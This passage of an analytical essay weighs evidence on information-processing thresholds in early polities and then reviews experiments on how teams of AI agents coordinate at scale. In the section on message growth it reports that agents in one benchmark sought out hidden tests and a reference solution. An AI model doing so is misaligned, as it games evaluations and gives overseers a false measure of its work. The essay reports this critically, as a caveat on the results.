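The second component captures only 6 percent of the variation. Each of the nine measures contributes about 11 percent of the total, so the pattern of thresholds depends on roughly half as much variation as a single measure contains. A small component can still matter, as the example of the wave shows, but with so little variation involved, the turning points could move if coders scored money or writing differently. Some of the averages near the middle of the range also come from only about 20 data points.

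The limits of the coding may also help produce the three phases. A village of 200 people and one of 2,000 will usually both score zero for writing and money, so they can differ only in size. A state that already has advanced money and every kind of text on the list can't score any higher for them, but its population can still grow. Growth in size would therefore dominate at both ends of the scale, and growth in record-keeping in the middle, even if writing did nothing to help polities grow. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. It seems safer to conclude that polities in the sample rarely had elaborate records while they were tiny and usually had them once they were very large.

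Another problem is that Seshat's records begin at a different time and stage of development in each area. Kohler and colleagues note that this strongly affects the first phase, because a polity can enter the database when it is already fairly large. Shin and colleagues found that polities fell into two clusters, one of simple societies and one of complex ones, and concluded that the gap probably resulted from these different starting points. This is a reason for caution about *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman 2020), which sorted 271 societies from a version of the same database and found two broad types.

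Only six of the 30 areas are in the Americas, and five of these never clearly passed the Scale Threshold, though Cahokia, near modern St Louis, came close around 1200 CE. The sixth, the Inka area around Cuzco, passed both thresholds with an extremely low score for record-keeping. Shin and colleagues suggest that American societies stayed smaller because they had no animals that could carry riders, and that they therefore had less need for writing.

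Coding decisions like that score are open to dispute. Steven Wernke, an archaeologist who studies the Andes, objects that Seshat's questions about writing are based on signs that stand for speech sounds, which khipus probably did not use. He argues that the Inka would fit the model better with fairer codes. He may be right, but if researchers revise codes mainly for cases that fit badly, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

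The areas in Europe, Asia and Africa are not fully independent evidence either. Many societies there borrowed writing or money from neighbours, so a similar sequence in two areas may reflect contact rather than a general rule. For reasons like these, Kohler and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original analysis, call the model tentative and their method somewhat crude.

### Ellyson's test of Johnson's ideas

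Laura Ellyson, an archaeologist at Washington State University, used Seshat to test whether hierarchy develops in the way Johnson proposed. She grouped the polities by whether they were below, between or above the two thresholds. For each group, she used multiple regression to estimate how closely each measure is related to the number of levels of hierarchy when the other measures stay the same.

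| Group | Measures that predicted more hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Below the Scale Threshold | Territory, largest settlement, government |
| Between the thresholds | Population, kinds of text |
| Above the Information Threshold | Territory, largest settlement, government, infrastructure |

If the thresholds model is right, size should matter most in the first and last groups, and record-keeping in the middle one. Kohler and colleagues consider the result mixed because only the first group clearly fits. Ellyson (2023) writes in *A complex adaptive systems (CAS) approach to social complexity* that the study confirmed Johnson's ideas about hierarchy and scale. The two verdicts are compatible. Some measure of size predicted hierarchy in every group, as Johnson would expect, but the pattern across the groups did not match the thresholds very well.

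The study tests Johnson's theory only indirectly, because Seshat records total population rather than the number of parties to a decision. According to *Information processing tied to emergence of hierarchy in human societies* (2022), a summary of the study, the database also had no figures for the number of officials at each level or the frequency of disputes. Sorting polities into the three groups can also hide real relationships, because the score used to sort them includes levels of hierarchy, which reduces the variation in hierarchy within each group.

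### Does growth slow down without writing?

A more direct test would measure how fast polities grow. If poor record-keeping limits growth, polities without writing should grow more slowly as they approach the Scale Threshold, then speed up once they have writing. If large polities have writing only because they have the resources for it, they should grow at much the same rate before and after they adopt it.

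In 2022 Kohler and colleagues knew of no study that had tried this. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, describes eight quantitative studies of social complexity. They include the thresholds paper and Ellyson's test, but none of the descriptions mentions a test of growth rates.

Seshat's 100-year intervals would make such a test difficult. In the Kansai region of Japan, for example, the score on the first component rose from −0.57 in 400 CE to 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. By 600 the region had a palace, a national treasury, Chinese script and a Chinese-style system of public finance. Its dominant clan expanded its territory considerably during the fifth and sixth centuries. Shin and colleagues presume that the new methods helped the clan expand, but a new ruler of several provinces would also have had good reasons to import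 scribes, and we can't tell from three data points which came first.

*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases, but that many societies became smaller because they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas or adapting to new conditions. Shin and colleagues suggest that some collapses without an obvious outside cause may have happened because record-keeping had not kept up with the polity's size, but they consider Seshat too small to test this. A fair test would have to include polities that survived with equally poor record-keeping.

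### War, farming and taxes

Many historians and biologists explain large societies by war instead. A group that can field more soldiers tends to conquer or absorb its neighbours, so customs and institutions that hold large groups together spread, even if they are burdensome. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* turned this idea into a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia in which the intensity of war depended on the spread of chariots, cavalry and other military technology, and on how rugged the land was.

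A later study by Turchin and others, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), used Seshat to compare war with other explanations. It tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination included more productive farming and new military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry. A summary in UCLA Anderson Review adds that military technology had the strongest effect, that how long a society had farmed also mattered, and that the researchers found no support for the other hypotheses.

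*Rise of the war machines*, by Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, found little sign that being large makes a state better at developing weapons. A polity's population, territory and quality of government played no major role in changes in its military technology. World population, connections between regions, and earlier advances such as iron-working and horse riding predicted those changes much better.

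The study measures the intensity of conflict only indirectly, through military technology, as Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains. This makes the result for cavalry hard to interpret, because horses also carry messages. A region that acquired riders could fight in new ways and also run courier relays like Persia's. Shin and colleagues say American polities stayed small because they had no animals that could carry riders. That lack would have limited both conquest and communication. Comparing places that had iron weapons but few horses with places that had horses but little iron might help to separate the two effects.

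War and record-keeping may also explain different things. War gives rulers a reason to expand and leaves the conquered little choice about joining a larger polity. The victors still have to find out what their new provinces can pay and whether orders reach them. Kohler and colleagues accept that polities competed everywhere but leave open whether the thresholds depend on competition. If the thresholds do, a large polity with poor records might last a long time where it had no better-organised rival nearby.

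People may also have adopted writing to keep track of taxes. Opie and Atkinson (2025) found that writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. Even in a small polity, a tax collector needs to know who has paid, and people who don't want to pay have no incentive to remember accurately. On this account, writing helps people handle conflicts of interest as much as large amounts of information. This fits the evidence from Mesopotamia, where rule by religious elites predicted the adoption of writing better than size did.

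Opie and Atkinson inferred the order of events from a family tree of languages, assuming that societies tend to inherit their institutions along with their language. This is questionable for writing, which has often spread between neighbours who speak unrelated languages, as when Japan took its script from China. Their result is also only about the order of events, and taxes could have come first without being the cause.

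### Tripolye towns without clear rulers

Another way to test the thresholds is to look at societies outside the original sample that seem not to fit, such as the Tripolye settlements north of the Black Sea. *Trypillia mega-sites* (Hofmann, Müller-Scheeßel and Müller, 2024) describes farming settlements of up to 320 hectares and around 10,000 people between about 4200 and 3600 BCE. Archaeologists have found no clear signs of rulers and no writing, although some small clay objects may have been used for counting.

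Kohler and colleagues give a maximum population of about 15,000, which is below the Scale Threshold for a whole polity but above the typical size of a capital there. Mischka, Mischka and colleagues (2026), in *The mega-structure at Stăuceni-‘Holm’, Botoşani county, Romania*, give at least 5,000 to 10,000 houses at the mega-sites and three to five people per house, which would mean 15,000 to 50,000 people, enough to reach the threshold. But they also report 2,930 houses at Maidanetske, one of the largest sites. Even if all of these were occupied at once, only about 9,000 to 15,000 people would have lived there, so the lower estimates seem more likely.

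The layout of Maidanetske suggests that households were grouped into smaller units for making decisions. If every house had taken part separately, there would have been about 4.3 million pairs of houses. Tripolye settlements had large buildings in prominent open places, and Maidanetske had 13 of them. Many archaeologists think they were assembly halls, each used by perhaps 50 to 150 households, with a larger one in the centre for the whole settlement. At Nebelivka, another large site, researchers have identified neighbourhoods that mostly had between 3 and 27 houses. A family could have settled some matters with its neighbours, others in the local hall and a few at the centre, which would be a sequential hierarchy on a very large scale.

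Hofmann and colleagues looked for signs of inequality in the floor areas of about 7,000 houses at 38 sites. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all houses are the same size and close to 1 if one house has nearly all the space. The coefficient fell from about 0.25 to 0.20 as the large settlements formed between 4200 and 3800 BCE. It then rose back to 0.25, and exceeded 0.3 in some of the smaller settlements that people moved to after about 3650. From around 3800, the smaller assembly halls shrank and eventually disappeared, while the central ones became larger and more elaborate.

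The researchers think that power became concentrated at the centre and that people left because they no longer had a say. *Tripolye 'mega-structures' were ancient community centers* (2019) quotes them as calling the sites an example of how humans should not govern. Their explanation is almost the opposite of what one would expect from scalar stress. If decisions in a crowded town had become too difficult, a stronger central authority should have helped the town survive. Perhaps that authority came too late, or the new leaders served their own interests.

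But the changes in house size are small, and a large house may have belonged to a large family rather than a rich one. Inequality also peaked after people had begun to leave, so the peak can't have caused the first departures. The evidence for assemblies is uncertain too. Archaeologists have excavated only six of the large buildings in detail and know most of the others from magnetic surveys. At Stăuceni, Mischka and colleagues dug inside one building where the survey seemed to show hearths and other fittings. Nearly all of the signals came from burnt clay debris, and the team could not tell what the building was for.

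Tripolye doesn't refute the thresholds model, because its polities were probably too small for the model to require writing. But they show that a town of 10,000 people could function without writing or obvious rulers, and Maidanetske was in use for about 350 years. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the settlements' fairly short duration may reflect a mismatch between size and record-keeping. That explanation is too flexible to count as evidence, because any town that lasted could be described as still below the threshold, and any that was abandoned as having come too close to it.

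### Teotihuacan and the Maya

The original sample left out some of the most important societies in Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and northern Central America. Gary Feinman and David Carballo, whose work Kohler and colleagues summarise, compared 30 cases there. They scored each case's writing on a ten-point scale and found only a weak tendency for larger polities to have more elaborate writing. Most of that tendency came from Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital.

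Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, was one of the largest cities in the ancient Americas but left much less writing than the Maya, whose polities were small. Feinman and Carballo think the use of writing depends as much on the form of government as on size. Maya rulers were more autocratic. Power in Teotihuacan seems to have been more widely shared, and its leaders may have relied more on speeches to crowds in public places.

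Teotihuacan is strong evidence against the claim that a large polity needs elaborate writing. The broader claim that it needs some effective way to share information could still be true if public speeches can replace writing. But a speech reaches only the people present, and an official can't use it a year later to check who has paid. If speeches, processions and street plans all count as processing information, it is hard to name a large society that didn't process information.

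The Maya are a problem for the other half of the model because their polities were small but literate. Shin and colleagues found no small societies with sophisticated record-keeping in their sample and suggested that such societies might be impossible. Kohler and colleagues respond by quoting the historian Simon Martin, who sees the Maya polities as parts of one interacting system. Together they might have had enough people to support scribes and a shared script. This suggests that the polity is the wrong unit for studying how writing develops. For this argument to be convincing, though, researchers would need a rule for drawing the boundaries of such systems everywhere, including around the polities that already fit the model. Otherwise they could enlarge the unit whenever a small society turned out to be literate.

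Feinman and Carballo also identify four periods in about 3,000 years when Mesoamerican settlements or polities grew markedly. New kinds of meeting place or new ways of communicating appeared before each period or at roughly the same time. Kohler and colleagues see some support for their model in this, but the model predicts two steps, not four, and it predicts that such innovations follow growth, whereas here they seem to precede it. The evidence fits better with another idea they discuss, that the means of handling information limit growth at every size, with no special threshold.

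### Athens and its neighbours

Ancient Greece raises the same question about units. The historian Ian Morris points out that the places that grew most in the first millennium BCE did not have the most new ideas in science, religion and philosophy. Athens was very inventive but small compared with the empires to its east. Morris attributes its success partly to its position as a major port in a dense network of cities, where people and ideas kept arriving from elsewhere.

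Borrowing explains part of the mismatch. The Greeks adapted their alphabet from existing Near Eastern scripts, so no Greek city had to be large enough to invent writing. A threshold could apply only to the first polities in a region that develop writing. An alphabet also takes less time to learn than hundreds of signs, which makes literacy more practical for a smaller society.

Seshat's measure of texts would add to the problem, because it includes history, philosophy and fiction. These are signs of a literate society, but a work of philosophy does little to help officials collect harbour dues. A city could score very highly for texts without being better at running its affairs.

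Greece mainly suggests that the polity is the wrong unit for explaining new ideas, though it is still a sensible unit for explaining integration. Greek cities gained information from a wider network by trading with each other and copying each other's inventions, but they still made their decisions separately and often went to war.

### Roads and signal fires at Chaco

Between about 1030 and 1140 CE, people without writing maintained a religious and political network centred on Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico. The network extended over some 160,000 square kilometres, about a hundred times the territory of many early states. If that area had been a circle, walking from the edge to the centre at 30 kilometres a day would have taken more than a week.

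They did build roads to distant settlements and a network of shrines on high ground. Kohler and colleagues think people at the shrines could have signalled to each other with fires at night or mirrors of the mineral selenite by day. Because such systems were uncommon in the region, the researchers see this as support for the idea that growing polities need better communication.

Chaco fits the model imperfectly, in much the same way as Tripolye. It never developed writing, which fits if it was still below the Scale Threshold, but its territory was far larger than that of most polities without records. It is unclear whether the whole area was one polity. The roads were partly symbolic, and settlements can share a religion and attend the same ceremonies without taking orders from the same centre.

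Communication may not have been the only reason for building the roads. *How far from Chaco to Orayvi* (Ellyson, Kohler and Cameron) found that large differences in household wealth appeared in the Chuska Valley and the Middle San Juan area before they did at Chaco. It suggests that people from those places may have helped to build the early great houses in the canyon. Wealthy families might have wanted roads to impress visitors or to bring in labour and goods. The signal fires are better evidence of a need to communicate, but a hilltop fire can send only a message agreed beforehand. It could have called people to a gathering, where they would still have had to talk.

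## Experiments and large projects with AI agents

Researchers can change the size of a group of AI agents while keeping almost everything else the same, which they can't do with a village. For example, they can run 10 or 1,000 copies of one language model and give each copy the same instructions. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) did this in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* to test whether such groups stop agreeing above a certain size.

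### Agreeing on an arbitrary choice

The agents chose between two options named with random letters, such as k and z. The researchers avoided meaningful names because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No". Half of the agents started with each option. At each turn, one randomly selected agent saw a list of all the others with their current choices and replied with the option it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier turns and no reason to prefer either letter.

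In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. In another simulation, the researchers split a group whenever its members failed to agree. A group of 150 agents running Llama 3 70B split repeatedly until the remaining groups were small enough to stay together.

For nearly all the models, one formula described how agents responded to the rest of the group:

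P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here P is the probability that an agent picks the first option, and m is the share of the group supporting that option minus the share supporting the other. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60 percent of the group supports an option, m is 0.2, and an agent picks that option about 60 percent of the time if β is 1 and about 77 percent of the time if β is 3. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to pick either option, whatever the value of m.

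Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which every atom tends to line up with the others. When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1 a majority forms, but stray choices can keep it from becoming unanimous. To reach full agreement quickly, a group of N agents needs

β > (log N) / 2

where log is the natural logarithm. A rough way to see why is to imagine that the group is already unanimous. Each agent then picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so one round of choices produces about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number is below one when β is greater than (log N)/2. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

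The requirement rises slowly as the group grows, but for most models β also fell. The critical group size, where β becomes too small, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was above 1,000, the largest size tested. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the trend towards larger groups matters more than the exact numbers.

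De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200, and conclude that some models can coordinate on a larger scale than informal human groups. But Dunbar's number is a limit on relationships, and these agents knew only each other's random name and letter. People who could see a full list of votes could probably follow the majority in a crowd of thousands too. The agents had no work to divide or plans to fit together, so the experiment measures conformity. A group that readily follows the majority will agree on a bad option as quickly as on a good one.

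### Which option wins

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that never saw the whole group. In each round, two agents each chose one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they did not, and each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, so that they could simulate thousands of agents with little compute.

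Nearly all populations, including very large ones, settled on one word, and the winner became more predictable as populations grew. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 percent to 100 percent as the population grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Populations sometimes settled on a different word from the one a single agent preferred at the start. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

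Adding more copies of a model can make a slight bias decide the outcome every time, because the copies share the bias and it doesn't average out. A large group of copies may agree easily, but their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is good.

Agreement can be harder when people and agents mix. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and saw each other's descriptions afterwards. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were. Compared with all-human groups, consensus was 8 percent stronger when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23 percent weaker at a third, 14.5 percent weaker at half, and slightly stronger at three-quarters.

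The agents ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people around them. When agents made up a third of the group, there were enough of them to form a rival camp, and when they made up three-quarters, the people moved towards the agents. The descriptions also shifted from words like "rabbit" and "sit" to words like "triangle" and "square". When the researchers used a weaker model for a third of the group, the group kept most of the consensus it had otherwise lost, so the result depends on the model as well as on the proportion of agents.

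### Which tasks suit a team

Real projects require agents to find things out, divide work and combine the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one structure, agents worked separately and a program put their answers together. In another, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In a third, all the agents debated with each other, and a fourth combined a central agent with some direct contact between the others.

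The table shows a single agent's average score on each set of tasks and the relative change in that score with the best and worst team structures.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
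| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, so one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check materials that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the object.

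Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45 percent. That threshold seems uncertain, because single agents in the table scored almost the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet teams did far better on financial analysis and hardly any better on command-line tasks. The exact threshold also depends on an estimated effect of team size that was not statistically significant. Whether the work can be divided seems a better guide to whether adding agents will help.

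Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer. This is a fair test of whether the structure itself helps, but a company in a hurry could give every agent as many steps as the single agent had. The teams had at most four agents, so the study provides little evidence about large groups.

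### Two agents changing one program

Software is a harder test of coordination, because two pieces of code that work separately can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and tested both features.

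When pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the work of adding two software features, they succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both. Messages took up to 20 percent of the agents' steps. The messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines, but did not significantly improve the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use.

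Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained its plan, but the other did not take the plan into account. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Only 26 percent came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Faster messages would do little to fix the first two problems. The agents also had no conflict of interest, since neither could succeed unless both features worked.

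The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If every agent's part had to work and the parts succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. If instead every pair of agents had a separate 68.6 percent chance of avoiding a clash, the rates would be about 32 and 10 percent. The actual results lie between these predictions. This suggests that problems grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs, but 46 tasks are too few to be sure.

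The pairs did worse than one agent partly because neither partner could see the other's code until the end. Many human programmers avoid this problem by merging their work often. Models newer than those available in January 2026 may also be better at keeping track of a partner's plans.

### How messages grow with team size

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and file that agents exchanged in 1,902 programming runs. In one of the two kinds of task, each agent held part of a program's description, and the team had to piece it together. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps in a chain, where each step used the previous step's output.

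When agents pieced together a description, the average number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. On the chained task, messages also grew almost in proportion to the square of team size. But many messages were first contacts between agents, and each pair exchanged fewer messages as the team grew. Agents on the chained task mostly kept in touch with a few others, while those piecing together a description kept talking to nearly everyone.

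On a longer chain with 16 steps, the growth stopped. Teams of four sent 21 messages on average, while teams of eight and sixteen both sent 47. The larger teams had switched from writing to individuals to addressing everyone at once:

| | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one agent | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Messages to the whole team | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Messages received, if everyone gets every team message | 121 | 522 |
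| Messages received per agent | 15 | 33 |

I calculated the last two rows, which suggest that when the team doubled, each agent sent about as many messages as before but had to read twice as many. People in a large meeting have the same problem. An agent can read 33 short messages in seconds, so the burden is small at 16 agents, but it would be much larger at 1,000 if each agent kept sending messages to all the others.

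Shared files reduced how much agents wrote on one kind of task. When Destefanis and Aste made teams of eight exchange information through files, the agents wrote about 42 percent fewer tokens on the task of piecing together a description, since a file, like an office record, has to be written only once. On the chained task they wrote about 10 percent more, because they were already passing their work along in files.

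Using more agents than the work needed also added messages. When eight agents shared a description with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62 percent of the messages, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything.

Another problem came from dividing the work too finely. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine out of ten runs on an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten times. Each time, the mistake was about whether to round figures at every step or only at the end, even though the team discussed rounding. The correct rule was in the instructions, but it affected two steps that now belonged to different agents.

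The success rates in this study should be read with some caution, because agents in the main runs could find the hidden tests and a reference solution, and some did. When the researchers repeated some of the experiments with decoys in place of those files, the findings about shared files held up, and agents still looked for the hidden tests in four-fifths of the runs.

### The cost of extra agents

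A team of coding agents can be worth using even if it uses more tokens than a single agent, as long as it does better work or finishes sooner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 tasks in which agents had to recreate a program that they could run without seeing its code. A lead agent assigned tasks to workers and combined the results. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Most teams also took longer, because the lead often had to wait for its workers.

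The value of extra workers depended on what they did. Workers who only explored the program and planned the new version raised the score as much as workers who helped with every stage, at half the cost. The researchers then varied the number of workers from two to sixteen. The gain over a single agent grew from 3.2 percent with two planners to 7.1 percent with sixteen. Adding agents to write or test code stopped helping after four. More programmers split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and additional testers found little new.

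Planning was especially useful here because the agents had to discover what the program did. On another set of tasks, where the agents received an outline of the code, extra programmers were more useful. Samway and colleagues also let agents message each other during the work, but this didn't improve the scores. In one kind of team, 84 percent of messages went to the lead, which would receive the workers' results anyway.

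The team size that looks best can depend on whether researchers count tokens per agent or in total. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were usually lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest. The total is more relevant because a customer wants one application however many agents build it. The comparison did not cover quality or speed, either of which could justify a larger team.

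### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has run much larger teams. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, an engineer there, describes hundreds of agents working on one project at once. They wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.

Cursor began with equal agents that coordinated among themselves using locks, which stop two agents from changing the same thing at once. According to a summary of Lin's account, *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks made the system more reliable, but the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

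Cursor then gave agents different roles. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished (Willison 2026, in a note on Lin's post). ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) reports that this system built a web browser in about a week. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that a later version used thousands of agents, with a main planner passing parts of the project to sub-planners.

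This is a simultaneous hierarchy, and it probably helped partly for the reason Johnson gave, since the workers no longer had to agree with each other. But the equal agents' reluctance to take on hard tasks had little to do with the number of pairs of agents, so assigning responsibility might have helped even in a small team. Cursor's engineers also changed several things as they went along, so this was not a controlled experiment. And a million lines of code could include a lot of poor code.

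Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, but this didn't concentrate messages on that agent or make the team more likely to succeed. These coordinators had only a title, whereas Cursor's planners had a different job from the workers.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of how a hierarchy can develop. They trained a model to act as a whole organisation, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent ran on the same model, and training rewarded them all for the organisation's result. At first, all the specialists usually reported directly to the chief executive. As training went on, the chief executive hired a lead engineer more often. In software projects, leads rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent.

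Other specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as each other's, and the chief executive relied on the lead instead of checking everyone separately. The lead wrote much of the program itself, rather than mainly summarising reports, and the others extended, tested and reviewed it. The hierarchy therefore seems to have helped partly by giving everyone one version of the program to work from.

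Zarov and colleagues compared the time spent on coordination with two simple models. Suppose each link takes a fraction c of an agent's time. With n agents, the share of the organisation's time spent on coordination is

c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone

2c(n − 1)/n if messages follow a reporting tree

With one specialist (n = 2), both formulas give c, and the measured share was 12 percent. With c set to 12 percent, the first formula predicts 96 percent for eight specialists, and the second, for a tree, predicts 21 percent. The measured share was 30 percent, much closer to the tree prediction. The researchers had already put a chief executive at the top, so they did not test whether equal agents would create a hierarchy on their own.

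The trained organisations scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 sets of tasks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. But a single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the overall gain. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with four specialists did best, while those with eight scored slightly below a single agent.

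Training mattered too. Two other models did worse in the same kind of organisation than they did alone on 12 of the 16 sets of tasks. This suggests that some of the poor teamwork in earlier experiments came from a lack of training in teamwork, though training didn't remove the overhead of coordination.

Training for teamwork also didn't make the agents cooperate in every situation. In one game, each agent could keep its money or put some into a shared pot that benefited everyone. Halfway through training, agents contributed 81 percent of their money on average, but by the end they contributed only about half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. Copies of one model can still act against each other's interests when the rules reward it, and enforcement can change that, much as it can among people.

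### Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents

Some of the largest projects have been in science. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the work took 88 hours and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years without a break.

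Anthropic announced a smaller run the same month. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. A biologist told CNN that this was essentially the same finding as unpublished work in Copenhagen.

These reports give the number of agents and the hours, but not who divided up the work or how agents shared what they found. The phrase "the group that made the final proof" suggests that OpenAI had more than one group, but it is hard to tell how integrated the agents were. A thousand agents can search different parts of a database with almost no contact, as long as something collects the results. In mathematics, unlike in most group decisions, a computer can sometimes check each step, so an agent can build on another's result without knowing or trusting whoever produced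 it.

Both runs therefore show that very many agents can contribute to one result. They are weaker evidence that so many agents could agree on a plan when no computer can check the answer. Samway and colleagues mention another study that used up to 1,024 agents on one programming task. Experiments like that one, which vary the number of agents on the same task, would reveal more about the limits of scale than a single successful run.

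### Sharing internal states instead of text

Agents in all these projects communicated mainly through text and files. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers, and converting them to text loses most of the detail. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. The list behind that choice might contain 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits, though much of this may be useless to another agent.

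In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) passed some of these numbers directly from one model to another. They paused the receiving model partway through its calculation, combined its numbers with those of the sending model, and let it continue. This improved results by up to 27 percent over exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation.

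Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents pass on their working memory, the stored result of processing everything they had read and thought so far. The agents were up to 14.6 percent more accurate than a single model or a team that used text, and wrote 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. These are the best results across several tests, so typical gains were smaller.

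The method works most easily between copies of the same model, because the numbers represent the same thing in each copy. Different models need a translator. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Cache-to-Cache* and found that it beat exchanging text by about 3 to 5 percent. Developers also need access to the models' internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't give customers. People can't read the exchanged numbers as they can messages, so it is harder to find out why a team made a mistake.

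These experiments used only a few agents and mostly tested them on questions with known answers. They didn't measure how the benefit changes as a group grows. An agent that receives the working memory of 100 others still has to work out which parts matter and what to do when they conflict.

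## Could AI collectives integrate more tightly than human societies?

People who expect AI collectives to become more integrated than any human society usually give a version of this argument:

1. Human societies can integrate only so far, because people speak slowly, keep up few relationships and cannot copy what they know into each other's heads.
2. AI agents can exchange information much faster, and developers can copy both the agents and their memories.
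3. AI agents can therefore integrate further than people can.

The argument that AI collectives could integrate more tightly than human societies holds only if slow speech, few relationships and separate memories are the main limits on human integration. Many proponents add that copies of one agent will have the same goals.

### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case for tighter integration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the inefficiency that arises when people want different things. He uses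 the term "collective superintelligence" for a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, he thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others.

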